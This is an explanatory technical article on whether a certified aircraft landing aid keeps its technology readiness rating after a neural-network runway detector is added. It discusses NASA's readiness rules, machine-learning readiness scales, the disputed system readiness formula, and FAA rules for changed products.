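# Adding a learned component to a certified system: what happens to its readiness

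## Readiness levels, certification and learned components

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a score from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, and under what conditions. NASA devised the scale, and other government agencies and many manufacturers now use versions of it to decide when a new technology can go into a larger system. The scale was developed around hardware, but engineers now also add learned components to aircraft, cars and software tools. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, rather than from rules that someone wrote out. The host system, which receives the new part, has often been in service for years, and people disagree about how much of its readiness remains after the addition.

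Suppose a certified landing aid has three parts. A navigation sensor picks up GPS signals and the radio beams of the Instrument Landing System, a ground-based aid at airports. A flight computer works out how far the aircraft has strayed from the approach path, and a display shows the pilots which way to correct. The aid has guided landings for years and is at TRL 9. Its maker now adds a forward-facing camera and a neural network that finds the runway in the camera's images.

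Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, a collection of images for training and testing such networks, describe a design in three stages. First, a network draws a box around the runway. A second stage finds key points inside the box, typically the runway's four corners, and a last stage, which can be ordinary geometry, computes the aircraft's position from those points. In the example, that position goes to the flight computer as one more input. From several kilometres out, the runway may be fewer than ten pixels wide, and Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, say that an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by up to hundreds of metres. An error in the first stage also affects the later stages and, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through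 Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), could compromise the entire guidance system.

The maker has not rewritten the flight computer's software or changed the display. Whether the landing aid is still at TRL 9 depends on what that rating originally meant.

### The nine levels

The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) says that a NASA researcher drew up the first readiness scale, with seven levels, in 1974. NASA must now use the version in *NPR 7123.1D*, its rules for systems engineering. Levels 1 to 3 run from a basic principle, through an idea for using it, to a proof of concept. At level 4, a rough version of a component works in the laboratory. At level 8, the final system has passed its qualification tests but has not yet flown a mission.

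The remaining levels matter most in arguments about readiness. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) illustrates them with terrain relative navigation, a technique closely related to the landing aid. This technique matches a descending Mars lander's camera images against a map made from orbit.

| Level | What engineers must show | How the Mars system reached it |
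|---|---|---|
| 5 | A component with realistic supporting parts performs as predicted in a relevant environment | 2013: a prototype computer, with an off-the-shelf camera and motion sensor, met its timing requirements in the laboratory |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype of a system or subsystem performs as predicted in a relevant environment | 2015: the prototype ran in real time on a helicopter over many kinds of scenery |
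| 7 | A prototype works in the actual operational environment | 2015: the prototype flew on a test rocket in two pinpoint landings |
| 9 | The final product succeeds in an actual mission | 2021: the system worked during the Mars 2020 rover's descent |

The levels in that table depend partly on the test environment. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020) defines the operational environment as the place where the final product will operate, and a relevant environment as a chosen part of it that puts the new technology under stress. For the camera network, level 5 might mean finding runways in realistic images on the kind of computer that will be used in flight. The network could not go higher on its own, because Beauchamp and Frerking cap any component tested in isolation at level 5. Level 6 would require testing the camera, the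 network and the position calculation together on a test aircraft, and level 7 would require testing a prototype of the whole landing aid on real approaches.

These boundaries leave room for judgement. Level 7 calls for the operational environment, but the Mars system was assigned that level after flying on a rocket on Earth, which someone judged, perhaps rightly, to be close enough. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, acknowledges that assigning levels takes judgement even when everyone agrees on the definitions.

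The same appendix describes a TRL as, at its most basic, a performance history. Because that history consists of particular events, a level is not a permanent property of an object, as its mass is. Kimmel and colleagues give the example of a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit, which is at TRL 9 for a mission to observe the Earth but may be at TRL 4 for a landing on Venus. The hardware is the same, but the requirements are different, and the old demonstrations do not show that the technology meets them. NASA therefore withdraws level 9, at least at first, from a flown system that moves into a changed architecture or environment.

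A TRL 9 rating is incomplete unless it specifies the use and the environment. It also needs a date, because GAO treats each assessment as a judgement at one point in time. The landing aid reached TRL 9 on approaches it flew using radio and satellite signals. Those approaches did not test a camera, or how the flight computer responds when a camera and a radio receiver give different positions for the aircraft.

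### Maturity, certification and safety

A readiness level measures maturity, meaning what engineers have demonstrated so far. Certification is a regulator's finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it. Safety depends on how often the product contributes to harm in use and how bad that harm is. A product can have some of these properties without the others, though they are easy to confuse because an airliner in good repair has all three.

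Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that lands the aircraft by itself, was certified long before it had much of a record. *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it was first certified in 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports one recorded real-world activation across those aircraft, which was successful. Regulators had approved the system and customers had bought it in quantity, but on a strict reading of NASA's table it was at level 8 until that emergency. It then moved to level 9 with no change in its certificate or in the risk to the next passenger.

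The Mars camera system, by contrast, is at readiness level 9 without a certificate from any aviation regulator. That rating would be weak evidence that the system would work over a regional airport in fog.

A system can also be harmless when it is neither mature nor certified. Kimmel and colleagues mention running new ground equipment in "shadow mode", in parallel with the equipment that does the actual work. The landing aid's maker could likewise send the camera network's output only to a recorder, so that even errors on every approach would hurt no one. Conversely, a mature and certified product becomes dangerous when an operator uses it in conditions it wasn't designed for, or when parts that each meet their specification combine badly, which engineers call an interaction hazard.

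GAO states explicitly that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level to a project. A technology reaches level 9 through a successful mission, which provides far less evidence than an aviation safety target requires. For large transport aircraft, the target that Valentin and colleagues cite is at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Airlines make roughly forty million commercial flights a year, so if each lasted two hours, the world's fleet would need more than twelve years to log a billion hours. No feasible amount of demonstration can show by itself that a product meets this target, so regulators look at how the manufacturer designed and checked the product as well as how it performed.

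In aviation, each function has a design assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect on safety. The closer the level is to A, the more evidence the maker must produce about how the function was specified, built and verified.

Much of the work on certifying learned components has avoided the highest levels of that scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites, among others, a runway-sign classifier that its makers call certifiable at level C and two projects on low-criticality uses. A landing aid that pilots rely on in poor visibility would normally be assigned a higher level, because misleading guidance close to the ground can kill everyone aboard.

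### What a learned component changes

Ordinary flight software starts from a list of requirements. An engineer can trace each one, such as warning the pilots when the sensor signal drops out, to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. A neural network consists of many numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs match labelled examples. The requirement to find the runway corresponds to all the weights together, so an engineer cannot trace it to particular lines of code. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with software built this way.

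Valentin and colleagues observe that, in practice, the assurance of a neural network often consists only of measuring its accuracy on images that its developers held back from training. They consider that insufficient, which is consistent with aviation's software standard, DO-178C, under which testing is only one part of verification and cannot show the absence of errors. A network can score well on held-back images whether it has learned the shape of a runway or relies on an accident of the data, such as the colour tint of a particular simulator.

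As their own remedy, Valentin and colleagues trained a runway network, broke its internal signals down into 512 recurring patterns, and sorted the patterns by whether each behaved the same way across four sources of images. The final stage of the network depended almost entirely on the consistent patterns. This is evidence that the network relies on runway geometry more than on scenery or haze, but it falls well short of tracing a requirement to code. Valentin and colleagues offer it as a necessary condition, since no one can yet fully explain how such a network reaches its output.

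Training data does part of the job that a specification does for code. The LARD 2.0 collection holds around 110,000 images, all from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. The globes cannot produce clouds or changing weather and offer little at night. Bougacha and colleagues found that an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes an image's label useless, so they worked out separate runway coordinates for every image source. A reviewer might notice from the requirements that a programmer forgot about fog, but could find the same omission in the training data only by noticing that none of the 110,000 images contains fog.

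The range of images also shapes the operating domain, the conditions for which engineers have designed and tested the component. In the domain Bougacha and colleagues define, the aircraft must be between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, within 3 degrees to either side, and on a vertical path angle between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. It may bank by up to 30 degrees until the last 2,500 metres, where the limit is 10 degrees. The weather must be good, and the runway must have painted threshold stripes.

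Conventional equipment has limits as well. A radio receiver that loses its signal, though, can detect the loss and raise a flag, whereas a network of this kind gives an answer regardless. The network that Valentin and colleagues built divides the picture into 256 patches and computes each corner's position as a weighted average of the patch centres:

position = Σ αₚ cₚ

Here cₚ is the centre of patch p, and the weights αₚ are positive and add up to 1. Such an average always exists, so the network will return four runway corners even for a photograph of open sea.

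A network can fail even inside its operating domain, because an image can satisfy every stated limit and still lack the features the network needs. Valentin and colleagues added a check that discards the output in such cases. The check scored 0.96 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is promising, but they tested it on an artificial set of images they built for the purpose.

Retraining also makes each update hard to review. The first version of LARD covered only airports with a single runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. A maker who trained on the first version and now wants to serve large airports will probably retrain on new images. With ordinary code, the maker could add a module for choosing between runways and leave the rest unchanged. Retraining can shift every weight in the network, including those used for landing approaches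 it already handled well, and a reviewer comparing the two versions sees only long lists of changed numbers.

NASA's readiness scale offers little help with learned components. The binding table has a column for software, but its criteria suit written code: most bugs removed at level 7, thorough debugging by level 8. It has no criteria for training data, and "debugged" is hard to apply to a part whose faults have no location. In a footnote to the best-practices guide, Kimmel and colleagues say that it "does not address the maturity of software itself", and send readers to NASA's separate software engineering rules. Beauchamp and Frerking, who both worked on the guide, explain that software TRLs were never standard among software engineers, so NASA took them out of its guideline. An assessor who follows the guide can therefore rate the subsystem that contains the camera network, but the guide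 does not cover the maturity of the network's own software.

The landing aid's maker therefore has three possible answers. The first is that the whole landing aid needs a new assessment, because its record is for a configuration that no longer exists. The second is that only the camera network, its connections and whatever else the change affects need new evidence, and the rest of the system keeps its existing status. The third is that a readiness level is unsuitable for a part that changes with each retraining, and that the maker should instead keep an up-to-date safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

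## The case for reassessing the whole system

People who want the whole landing aid reassessed argue that its old readiness score applied only to the original arrangement of parts. They say the score should not carry over to the arrangement with a camera and a neural network, because that arrangement has not flown any approaches. Their argument does not depend on the sensor, the flight computer or the display having got worse.

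Reassessing the whole system matters because engineers can't count on good parts to work well together. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, cite Henderson and Clark's 1990 distinction between knowing a system's components and knowing how they connect. Henderson and Clark argued that systems often fail because people study the components and overlook the connections. Sauser and colleagues give the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. Engineers had evaluated two of its technologies independently, but one used metric units and the other English units, and the mismatch contributed to the loss of the spacecraft. An assessor who scored each technology separately could correctly have given both high marks.

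Taken literally, though, the argument applies to too many changes. A new backlight in the pilots' display also produces a configuration that has never flown, but nobody wants to remove a landing aid's readiness rating because of it. Anyone who holds this view needs a way to decide which changes count and how much each should lower the rating.

### NASA's rules for reuse, weakest parts and integration

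NASA's appendix on technology assessment contains three rules that support reassessing the whole system. The rules are guidance, because NASA offers the procedure as an example to follow and wrote the appendix as a stopgap until a fuller handbook was ready.

Under the reuse rule, a flown system whose architecture and environment have changed drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5, "at least initially". Assessors may later settle on 6 or 7 if they find that the new environment or architecture is close enough to the old one. They cannot return the system straight to 9, which NASA calls the most important thing to realise about such a system.

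The landing aid's architecture has plainly changed, since it now has a fourth part and a new route by which positions reach the computer. Its environment seems to have changed too, even though the aircraft flies the same approaches to the same airports, because an environment matters through its effects on the equipment. Low sun and wet tarmac were present before, but they don't affect a radio receiver, so years of successful landings provide no evidence about how a camera performs in those conditions. The maker could still argue that the environment is the same, because the wording leaves room for dispute. NASA (2023) lists definitions that people could interpret differently among the problems that led the agency to write its newer guide. Even if the maker won that argument, the aid would gain only a level or two, because a familiar environment brings it to 6 or 7.

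Under the minimum rule, a system's TRL is no higher than the lowest TRL among its parts. Suppose the detector (the camera, the network and the position calculation together) has worked as a prototype on a test aircraft and reached TRL 6. The landing aid is then at TRL 6 or lower, however ready its other parts are.

Under NASA's integration rule, if engineers have never put the parts together as a unit, the unit's readiness level is lower than that of its parts, even when every part is mature. NASA gives no formula for the size of the drop, which depends on how complex the integration is. The engineers judge that complexity together, and NASA wants a good cross-section of senior people to take part.

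Older NASA texts give limited support for reassessing the whole system. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, the white paper that set out all nine levels in detail, Mankins (1995) writes that upgrades such as a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle that is already flying "would start over at the appropriate level". This applies to the engine, and Mankins does not say what happens to the vehicle. NASA similarly explains that a major improvement to the space shuttle's fuel cells would begin at TRL 1 while the original design stayed at TRL 9. Mankins also lists a new artificial intelligence tool in operational mission control as an example of new technology that can go into an existing system at level 9.

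A defender of whole-system reassessment can accept all of this. The original fuel cell stays at level 9 because that rating applied only to the original design, and the improved cell is a second design with its own record. But neither text gives a level for the shuttle with the improved cell installed. The landing aid presents the same kind of case, and only the rules in NASA's appendix cover it.

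### Scales written for machine learning

NASA wrote those rules with spacecraft hardware in mind. In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues drew on spacecraft engineering and machine learning to write a scale from 0 to 9 for learned components. Levels 0 to 2 cover ideas and experiments on sample or simulated data. At level 3 the code becomes good enough for a prototype, at level 4 the team tests the model on real data from its intended use, and at level 5 the team starts to treat it as a module of a larger application. The code reaches product quality at level 6. The team then integrates the model into an existing production system at level 7, tests the final version at level 8, and deploys it with continuous monitoring at level 9. Each level ends with a review, and a TRL card records the data, assumptions and known weaknesses.

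Lavin and colleagues require any change to a deployed product's components or modules to go back to level 7 or earlier. They also score a system at the level of its lowest part, so the whole product goes back with the module. Their reason is that adding or modifying the features a model uses often has unintended consequences, such as delays or bias. At level 7, the team tests the module inside the production system, including against a fixed reference dataset kept for comparing each model with its successors.

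One of their examples, a tool that helps specialists examine slides of brain tissue for cancer, shows why a learned component makes the configuration argument stronger. Its card, at level 4, lists an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer. It also lists a key assumption, that the images in use come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a warning that a change of imaging source will require retraining the full model. A hospital that replaces its slide scanner, even with a better one, therefore undermines the evidence for the learned component without touching it. The landing aid could have the same problem. A maintenance engineer who fits a camera with a slightly different lens changes every image the network receives, even though the swap is routine. An assessor who looks only at the replaced part would miss the effect on the learned component.

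Levels with the same number are not equivalent on the two scales. NASA's level 7 calls for a prototype in the operational environment, while Lavin and colleagues' level 7 is a stage of integration work, so a return to 7 on their scale is not a milder penalty than a return to 5 on NASA's. They intend their process to be light and describe NASA's as "overkill" for most machine learning. They support the return rule with accounts of projects, including one that grew out of Lavin's research. These accounts show that teams can follow the rule, but not how many failures it has prevented.

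*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, August 2026) also uses the minimum rule. It merges Lavin and colleagues' scale with two others into a Unified AI Readiness Level, whose nine levels depend mainly on where the evidence comes from: a laboratory for levels 1 to 4, a relevant or simulated environment for 5 and 6, and the operational environment for 7 to 9. Six further questions, which can only lower the result, cover the specification, the existence, quality and legality of the data, expert knowledge, and the maturity of the algorithm. For example, doubt about the right to use the training data caps the level no matter how well the experiments went. Level 9 also requires monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the data or in what the data mean, so a product launched without such monitoring stays at level 8.

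Vasquez and colleagues describe nearly the same case as the landing aid. When a pipeline couples a mature, deployed component with a newly prototyped one, they give the whole pipeline the prototype's readiness level. They usefully restrict this rule to essential parts, since otherwise a minor experimental part, such as a cabin reading lamp, would determine the readiness level of an entire airliner.

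The scale by Vasquez and colleagues has a weakness for this purpose. They designed it so that a panel of language models could assign levels from a written description, and they tested the panel on graduate theses. Only explicit evidence of a gap triggers a cap, so a description that leaves out one of the six questions is not marked down. That is reasonable for sorting theses, but it would be a poor way to assess a landing aid whose maker had not thought about night approaches.

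Three scales now agree on the minimum rule, but they weren't developed independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lavin and colleagues adapted NASA's scale, and Vasquez and colleagues took the system-level rule from Lavin and colleagues. The rule also doesn't account for how parts are connected, so the landing aid gets a 6 whether the detector has a well-tested connection to the flight computer or a loose cable.

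### Scoring the connections

An integration readiness level (IRL) fills that gap by scoring each connection between two parts on a scale from 1 to 9. The table below lists the levels used by Sauser and colleagues, illustrated with the link between the detector and the flight computer.

| IRL | What engineers must show | In the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have identified the interface | Positions will travel over the aircraft's data bus |
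| 2 | One part can influence the other through it | A test message from the detector reaches the computer |
| 3 | The parts exchange data that each can interpret | The computer reads the message as a position |
| 4 | The data received are the data sent, and something checks this | A checksum exposes a corrupted position |
| 5 | At least one part can start, manage and end the connection | The computer can cut the detector off |
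| 6 | The parts label, translate and structure what they exchange | Both use metres from the same point on the runway |
| 7 | The connection meets its requirements | Positions arrive quickly and reliably enough |
| 8 | The integrated system works in a demonstration in its environment | A test aircraft flies approaches with the complete aid |
| 9 | The integration succeeds in real missions | Crews land with it in service |

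Sauser and colleagues note that many failed integrations never got past IRL 3, because people assumed that two technologies that could exchange information were fully integrated. The Mars Climate Orbiter's unit mismatch would have kept it from IRL 6. Gove and colleagues, who developed the scale, tried it on that spacecraft, the European rocket Ariane 5 and two cases from the Hubble Space Telescope, and found that it revealed immature connections that earlier measures had missed. They already knew how each project had turned out, so this is a fairly weak test.

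A learned component can also satisfy every definition up to IRL 6 while its output is wrong, because those definitions concern whether information gets across intact. A detector could, for example, report a position 200 metres from the true one in correctly labelled metres. Whether it would fail at IRL 7 depends on what the maker wrote into the requirements. Sauser, Forbes and colleagues (2009), in *Defining an Integration Readiness Level for Defense Acquisition*, asked 33 specialists from government and industry to rate possible criteria for each level. At IRL 3, the only criterion that stood out as critical was the completion of high-level diagrams of the system's interfaces. Such a diagram would correctly show an arrow from the detector to the computer, but it would not show how well the detector works in fog.

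### The formula for system readiness

The system readiness level (SRL) combines both kinds of score into a single index for the whole system. Sauser and colleagues first divide every TRL and every IRL by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. Write *t*ⱼ for the resulting score of part *j*, and *r*ᵢⱼ for that of the link between parts *i* and *j*. Each part then gets its own index:

SRLᵢ = (1/*n*ᵢ) Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ *t*ⱼ

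The sum covers the part itself and every part directly linked to it, *n*ᵢ parts in total. The part's index is therefore the average of link score times TRL score over these parts. The system's SRL is the unweighted average of the indices of all its parts.

Two conventions affect the result. First, a pair of parts with no link between them gets an IRL of 0. Sauser and colleagues had earlier used 9 for such pairs, but changed it after finding that it raised the index. Second, each part has a perfect link to itself, which they defend on what they call philosophical grounds, by analogy with a person who keeps the self "intact and uncorrupted". The self-link means that a part with a single connection gets half of its index directly from its own TRL.

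In the original landing aid, the sensor and the display each link only to the flight computer. All three parts are at TRL 9 and both links are at IRL 9. Dividing each level by 9 makes every term 1, so the SRL is 1. Adding the detector introduces a part at TRL 6 and a link to the computer at IRL 3. The computer can read the detector's messages, but nobody has taken the integration further. Dividing by 9 again gives 2/3 for the detector's TRL and 1/3 for its link's IRL.

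- Sensor: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00
- Display: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00
- Flight computer: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 × 2/3) / 4 = 0.81
- Detector: (2/3 + 1/3 × 1) / 2 = 0.50
- Whole system: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.81 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.83

Sauser and colleagues provide a table that maps the index to the phases of a US defence programme. Scores from 0.40 to 0.59 correspond to technology development, 0.60 to 0.79 to system development and demonstration, 0.80 to 0.89 to production, and 0.90 or above to operations and support. By that table, the landing aid, at 0.83, is ready for production. NASA's minimum rule puts the same aid at 6 at most, which is a prototype in a relevant environment, and the reuse rule puts it at 5 until someone shows that a higher level is justified. The SRL is meant to correct assessments that overlook integration, yet here it produces the most favourable result of the three for a system whose new part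 has barely been integrated with the old ones.

The phase boundaries were derived from sample systems and were still being checked in 2009, and organisations were advised to set their own. The boundaries were also deliberately set so that systems could enter production before full maturity, because many military and space systems cannot face their real environment until they are deployed. But the landing aid's score has a more basic problem than where the boundaries lie.

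One defect is that the sensor and the display keep perfect scores of 1.00, because the formula counts only direct links and neither part connects directly to the detector. But the display now shows pilots corrections that may come from a misread camera image, and the computer has to weigh the sensor's signal against a competing one. If the detector mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the error reaches the crew through a display that still scores 1.00. The formula multiplies by the link scores only once; multiplying a second time would include the effect of parts two links away.

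The average causes another problem. Suppose the aid also includes six more mature parts, such as a data recorder and a second display, all at 9 and none attached to the flight computer. Each has an index of 1, so the system's SRL becomes (3.31 + 6) / 10, or 0.93. This moves the index from production to operations and support, although the detector is as likely as before to mislead a pilot. If the maker wires the six parts to the flight computer instead, the SRL is slightly higher, at 0.94, because the computer's average now includes more high-scoring connections to offset the low-scoring one.

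A few variations show how far one strength can hide one weakness.

| Version of the landing aid | SRL | Phase | Lowest TRL | Lowest IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three parts | 1.00 | Operations and support | 9 | 9 |
| Detector at TRL 6, link at IRL 3 | 0.83 | Production | 6 | 3 |
| The same, plus six mature parts elsewhere | 0.93 | Operations and support | 6 | 3 |
| Detector at TRL 3, link at IRL 6 | 0.83 | Production | 3 | 6 |
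| Detector at TRL 6, link at IRL 7 | 0.90 | Operations and support | 6 | 7 |

The fourth row is perhaps the strangest, because the detector is only a proof of concept (TRL 3) and the landing aid still rates as ready for production. It gets the same score as the version with a flight-tested prototype because TRL and IRL are interchangeable in the formula when a new component's only link is to a fully mature computer.

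### The dispute over the arithmetic

Kujawski, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, argued against the index at a defence industry conference. *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* (Kujawski, 2010) calls it "misleading and therefore worse than useless". The main objection is that TRLs and IRLs are ordinal. They rank levels, as finishing positions rank runners, but don't measure the distance between them. Averaging a first and a third place doesn't show that a runner effectively came second, and multiplying positions makes even less sense. The SRL calculation both multiplies and averages these levels.

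Mankins's notes on cost suggest that the distances between readiness levels are uneven. Reaching level 4 probably takes several times the investment of level 3, and level 5 several times that of level 4. Level 9, however, costs less than level 8.

The spacing between readiness levels can decide which system scores higher. A maker might have to choose between a detector that has already qualified on a similar aircraft, at TRL 8, but whose link to this flight computer is only at IRL 3, and a prototype at TRL 6 with a better developed link, at IRL 6. The formula gives the landing aid 0.86 with the qualified detector and 0.88 with the prototype, so the maker should choose the prototype. If each level instead counted twice as much as the one below it, so that level 9 was worth 1, level 8 a half and level 7 a quarter, the definitions and order of the levels would stay the same, but the aid would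 score 0.75 with the qualified detector and 0.72 with the prototype. The recommendation would reverse with no change in the detectors or the evidence about them, and the definitions don't specify which spacing to use.

Kujawski also found that an extra connection can lift a part's index above the part's own TRL. In a three-part example, linking a component at TRL 6 to a fully mature one raised its index from 0.59 to 0.73, above the 0.67 that TRL 6 is worth by itself. The example is flawed because the added link is at IRL 9, which Sauser and colleagues' definitions allow only if the technologies it joins are also at TRL 9. But the same problem occurs in the last row of the table above, where the link is at a permissible IRL 7 and the detector's index is 0.72, so a better cable makes the network look more mature than it is.

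Sauser and colleagues, who developed the index, have answered the complaint that a system is only as good as its weakest part. They say that using the minimum would hide the technologies that are ahead of schedule, from which a manager might want to move money. They also say that nobody should judge a system by the composite number alone. In their worked example, a naval system of 20 technologies, the composite was 0.76 but the individual indices ran from 0.58 to 1.00. The lowest belonged to a technology that would have looked finished on a list of TRLs, since it was at TRL 9, but both of its links were at IRL 5.

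This reply works for the landing aid's detector, whose individual index is 0.50, in the technology development range. A careful manager would notice that. But this supports listing the individual indices and gives no reason to average them. It also doesn't help with the sensor and the display, which look perfect even in the list.

When Kujawski sent the slides to Sauser before the conference, Sauser replied that each claim had counterarguments and that the SRL had been working well as a managerial tool for customers, who would be glad to talk. Kujawski complains that the promised contact details never came. The developers had compared the SRL in print to the grade point average and other composite scores that people readily accept. Kujawski answers that universities do not multiply grades together, and that a project with a low score on a critical technology should not advance just because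 its other scores are high.

The two sides are partly discussing different uses of the index. A project manager deciding which neglected connection to fund next may find a rough index useful, even if its arithmetic is bad, because computing it forces someone to look at every link. Satisfied customers are evidence that the index helps with that decision, but not that a system scoring 0.83 is ready for use, which is what the landing aid's maker would be using the number to claim.

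*System Maturity and Architecture Assessment Methods, Processes, and Tools* (Sauser, 2012) later conceded that the method had still not reduced the subjectivity of assessments, though it had shown its usefulness in a series of validations with military programmes and contractors. The report classes TRLs and IRLs as soft metrics, which depend on human judgement and can give very different results when different people apply them outside their proper context.

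Other researchers have tried to repair the formula. *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) sets out four properties that any such index ought to have and discusses tropical algebra as an alternative to ordinary matrix multiplication. In tropical algebra, taking a minimum or a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. Taking a minimum is safe with ordinal scores because it uses only their order, so respacing the levels cannot change which part is lowest. However, adding a TRL to an IRL still requires the distances between levels, which nobody knows.

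Ross (2016), in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels to Department of Defense Research*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, takes up Kujawski's complaint and demands that an SRL never exceed the TRL. Ross also objects that the original index doesn't define in words what a given value means, and that the IRL definitions suit information technology better than, say, a mechanical joint. The replacement multiplies a part's TRL by the average readiness of its connections and by a score for how ready it is for manufacture, both measured against what the project should have achieved by that stage. With both factors at 1 or below, a good cable can no longer raise a part's score above its own TRL. But the system's score is still an average over the parts, so six mature additions would again make the landing aid look more ready than it is.

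### Reassessment without a single number

None of this weakens the claim that the modified aid has lost its old rating, because that claim rests on what engineers have and have not demonstrated rather than on the arithmetic. It does mean that the maker cannot reassess the system by calculating a score from four TRLs and three IRLs.

Kujawski proposes two simple substitutes. The first is a table that counts the parts and links at each level. For the landing aid, it would show three parts at TRL 9 and one at TRL 6, and two links at IRL 9 and one at IRL 3. The second is a pair of minimums, the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, which here is (6, 3). Both require only counting, and neither improves when someone adds a data recorder. The pair also keeps the two kinds of weakness separate, so a reader can see whether a part or a link is less mature. Kujawski says neither substitute estimates how long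 the remaining work will take, what it will cost or how likely it is to fail, and wants a quantitative risk analysis for that.

NASA's appendix describes how an assessor would fill in such a table, starting with the whole system and working down through subsystems to components. At each step, the assessor asks what unit engineers have built, at what scale, and in what environment they have tested it. For the landing aid, the top line records that nobody has built and flown the four parts together. The assessor then sorts the old records by what they cover. Years of data on how the sensor flags a lost signal still count, because they are about the sensor itself. The flight computer also has years of data, but only on blending satellite and radio positions. The display has always drawn smooth corrections, so its record would not show whether pilots can follow a correction that jumps, which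 might happen if the computer switches between sources during an approach.

To reassess the whole system, the maker must explain why each old test result still applies to the new arrangement, but need not repeat every test. NASA recommends an experienced and balanced team, whose members need not all be specialists in the technology, and an independent group to review its work. Sauser's 2012 report proposes tying each score to documents that engineers already produce, such as the diagrams and data models of the US Defense Department's architecture framework, so that a second assessor could check how the score was reached. After assigning the levels, the assessors separately estimate how hard it will be to raise them, which NASA calls the advancement degree of difficulty. Moving the detector's link from IRL 3 to IRL 7 may take a few months of ordinary engineering, while moving the detector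 from TRL 6 to TRL 7 could take much longer if it has to wait for winter weather.

This procedure is sensible for a single large change, but it fits less well with how people maintain learned components. NASA designed the assessment for projects in development and schedules the final one just before the preliminary design review, long before a product enters service. The landing aid's maker may want to retrain the network every few months as new airports and images come in, and each retrained network is, strictly, a new part in a new configuration. A full team would then have to meet several times a year to review the sensor, the computer, the display and all their records. Most of the sensor's entries would be unchanged each time, so the maker could reasonably question the need to review them again.

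## The case for reassessing only what the change affects

Supporters of limited reassessment accept that a new arrangement needs new evidence, but they want engineers to trace what a change affects and reassess only that. They would not, for example, review the sensor's records after every retraining.

Their best argument is that reassessing the whole system can delay safety fixes. Suppose the landing aid's maker discovers that the network misreads wet runways and that retraining can fix this. If every retraining sets off a review of the whole aid, the fix reaches crews months later, and the maker has a reason to save up several fixes for one review. Meanwhile, aircraft keep flying with a known weakness. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advises the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a similar warning about older aircraft. Its *Addendum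 to Final Report* (2026) argues that an upgrade can become too expensive to make if it triggers too many new requirements. The committee bases this on incentives and gives no count of abandoned upgrades.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also wrote that the assurance effort for an AI system should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. A tool needs its own approval if its output goes unchecked into safety work, but may not need it if someone independently checks all its output.

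A long series of small changes can leave an aircraft significantly different from the original, though, and before 2000, US applicants could make many changes without meeting the latest standards. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) tightened the rules because manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and modifying existing ones more often. Today's rules are meant to account for accumulated changes without requiring applicants to recertify the whole aircraft.

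### How aviation approves a modification

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of a design. A manufacturer changing its own design usually applies for an amended type certificate. Another company modifying an aircraft, perhaps by fitting a camera, applies for a supplemental type certificate. The changed-product rule, section 21.101 of the US regulations, covers both kinds of application. EASA's counterpart is 21.A.101.

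The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) explains how to apply the rule. The applicant first describes the change and adds earlier ones of the same kind. If an aircraft's weight rose by 4% and then 3% without any update to the standards it had to meet, a further 5% rise counts as about 12%. The applicant then checks whether the change is "substantial", meaning so extensive that most of the existing evidence no longer applies. Changing an all-metal helicopter to an all-composite one is substantial and requires a new type certificate.

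For smaller changes, the applicant groups those that depend on each other and assesses whether each group is "significant". A change is significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA applies these tests to the aircraft as a whole.

Whether a change is significant determines which edition of the standards applies. After a significant change, the changed and affected areas must meet the standards in force on the date of application, unless doing so would add little safety or be impractical. After a change that is not significant, the applicant can usually keep to the standards from the original certification. In both cases, the applicant does not reassess the unaffected areas.

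The applicant proposes the classification, and the FAA makes the final decision. The applicant must also justify to the FAA any claim that an area is unaffected. To make decisions more predictable, the FAA publishes examples, including these for large transport aircraft.

| Change | Significant? | The FAA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| First installation of an automatic landing system | Yes | The aircraft was not designed for it, and it may affect crew workload and other systems |
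| Voice-activated controls | Probably | Certification did not anticipate this way of giving commands |
| More than 10% extra design weight | Yes | The loads on the structure rise significantly |
| One integrated avionics system replaces another | No | The same assumptions should hold for both |
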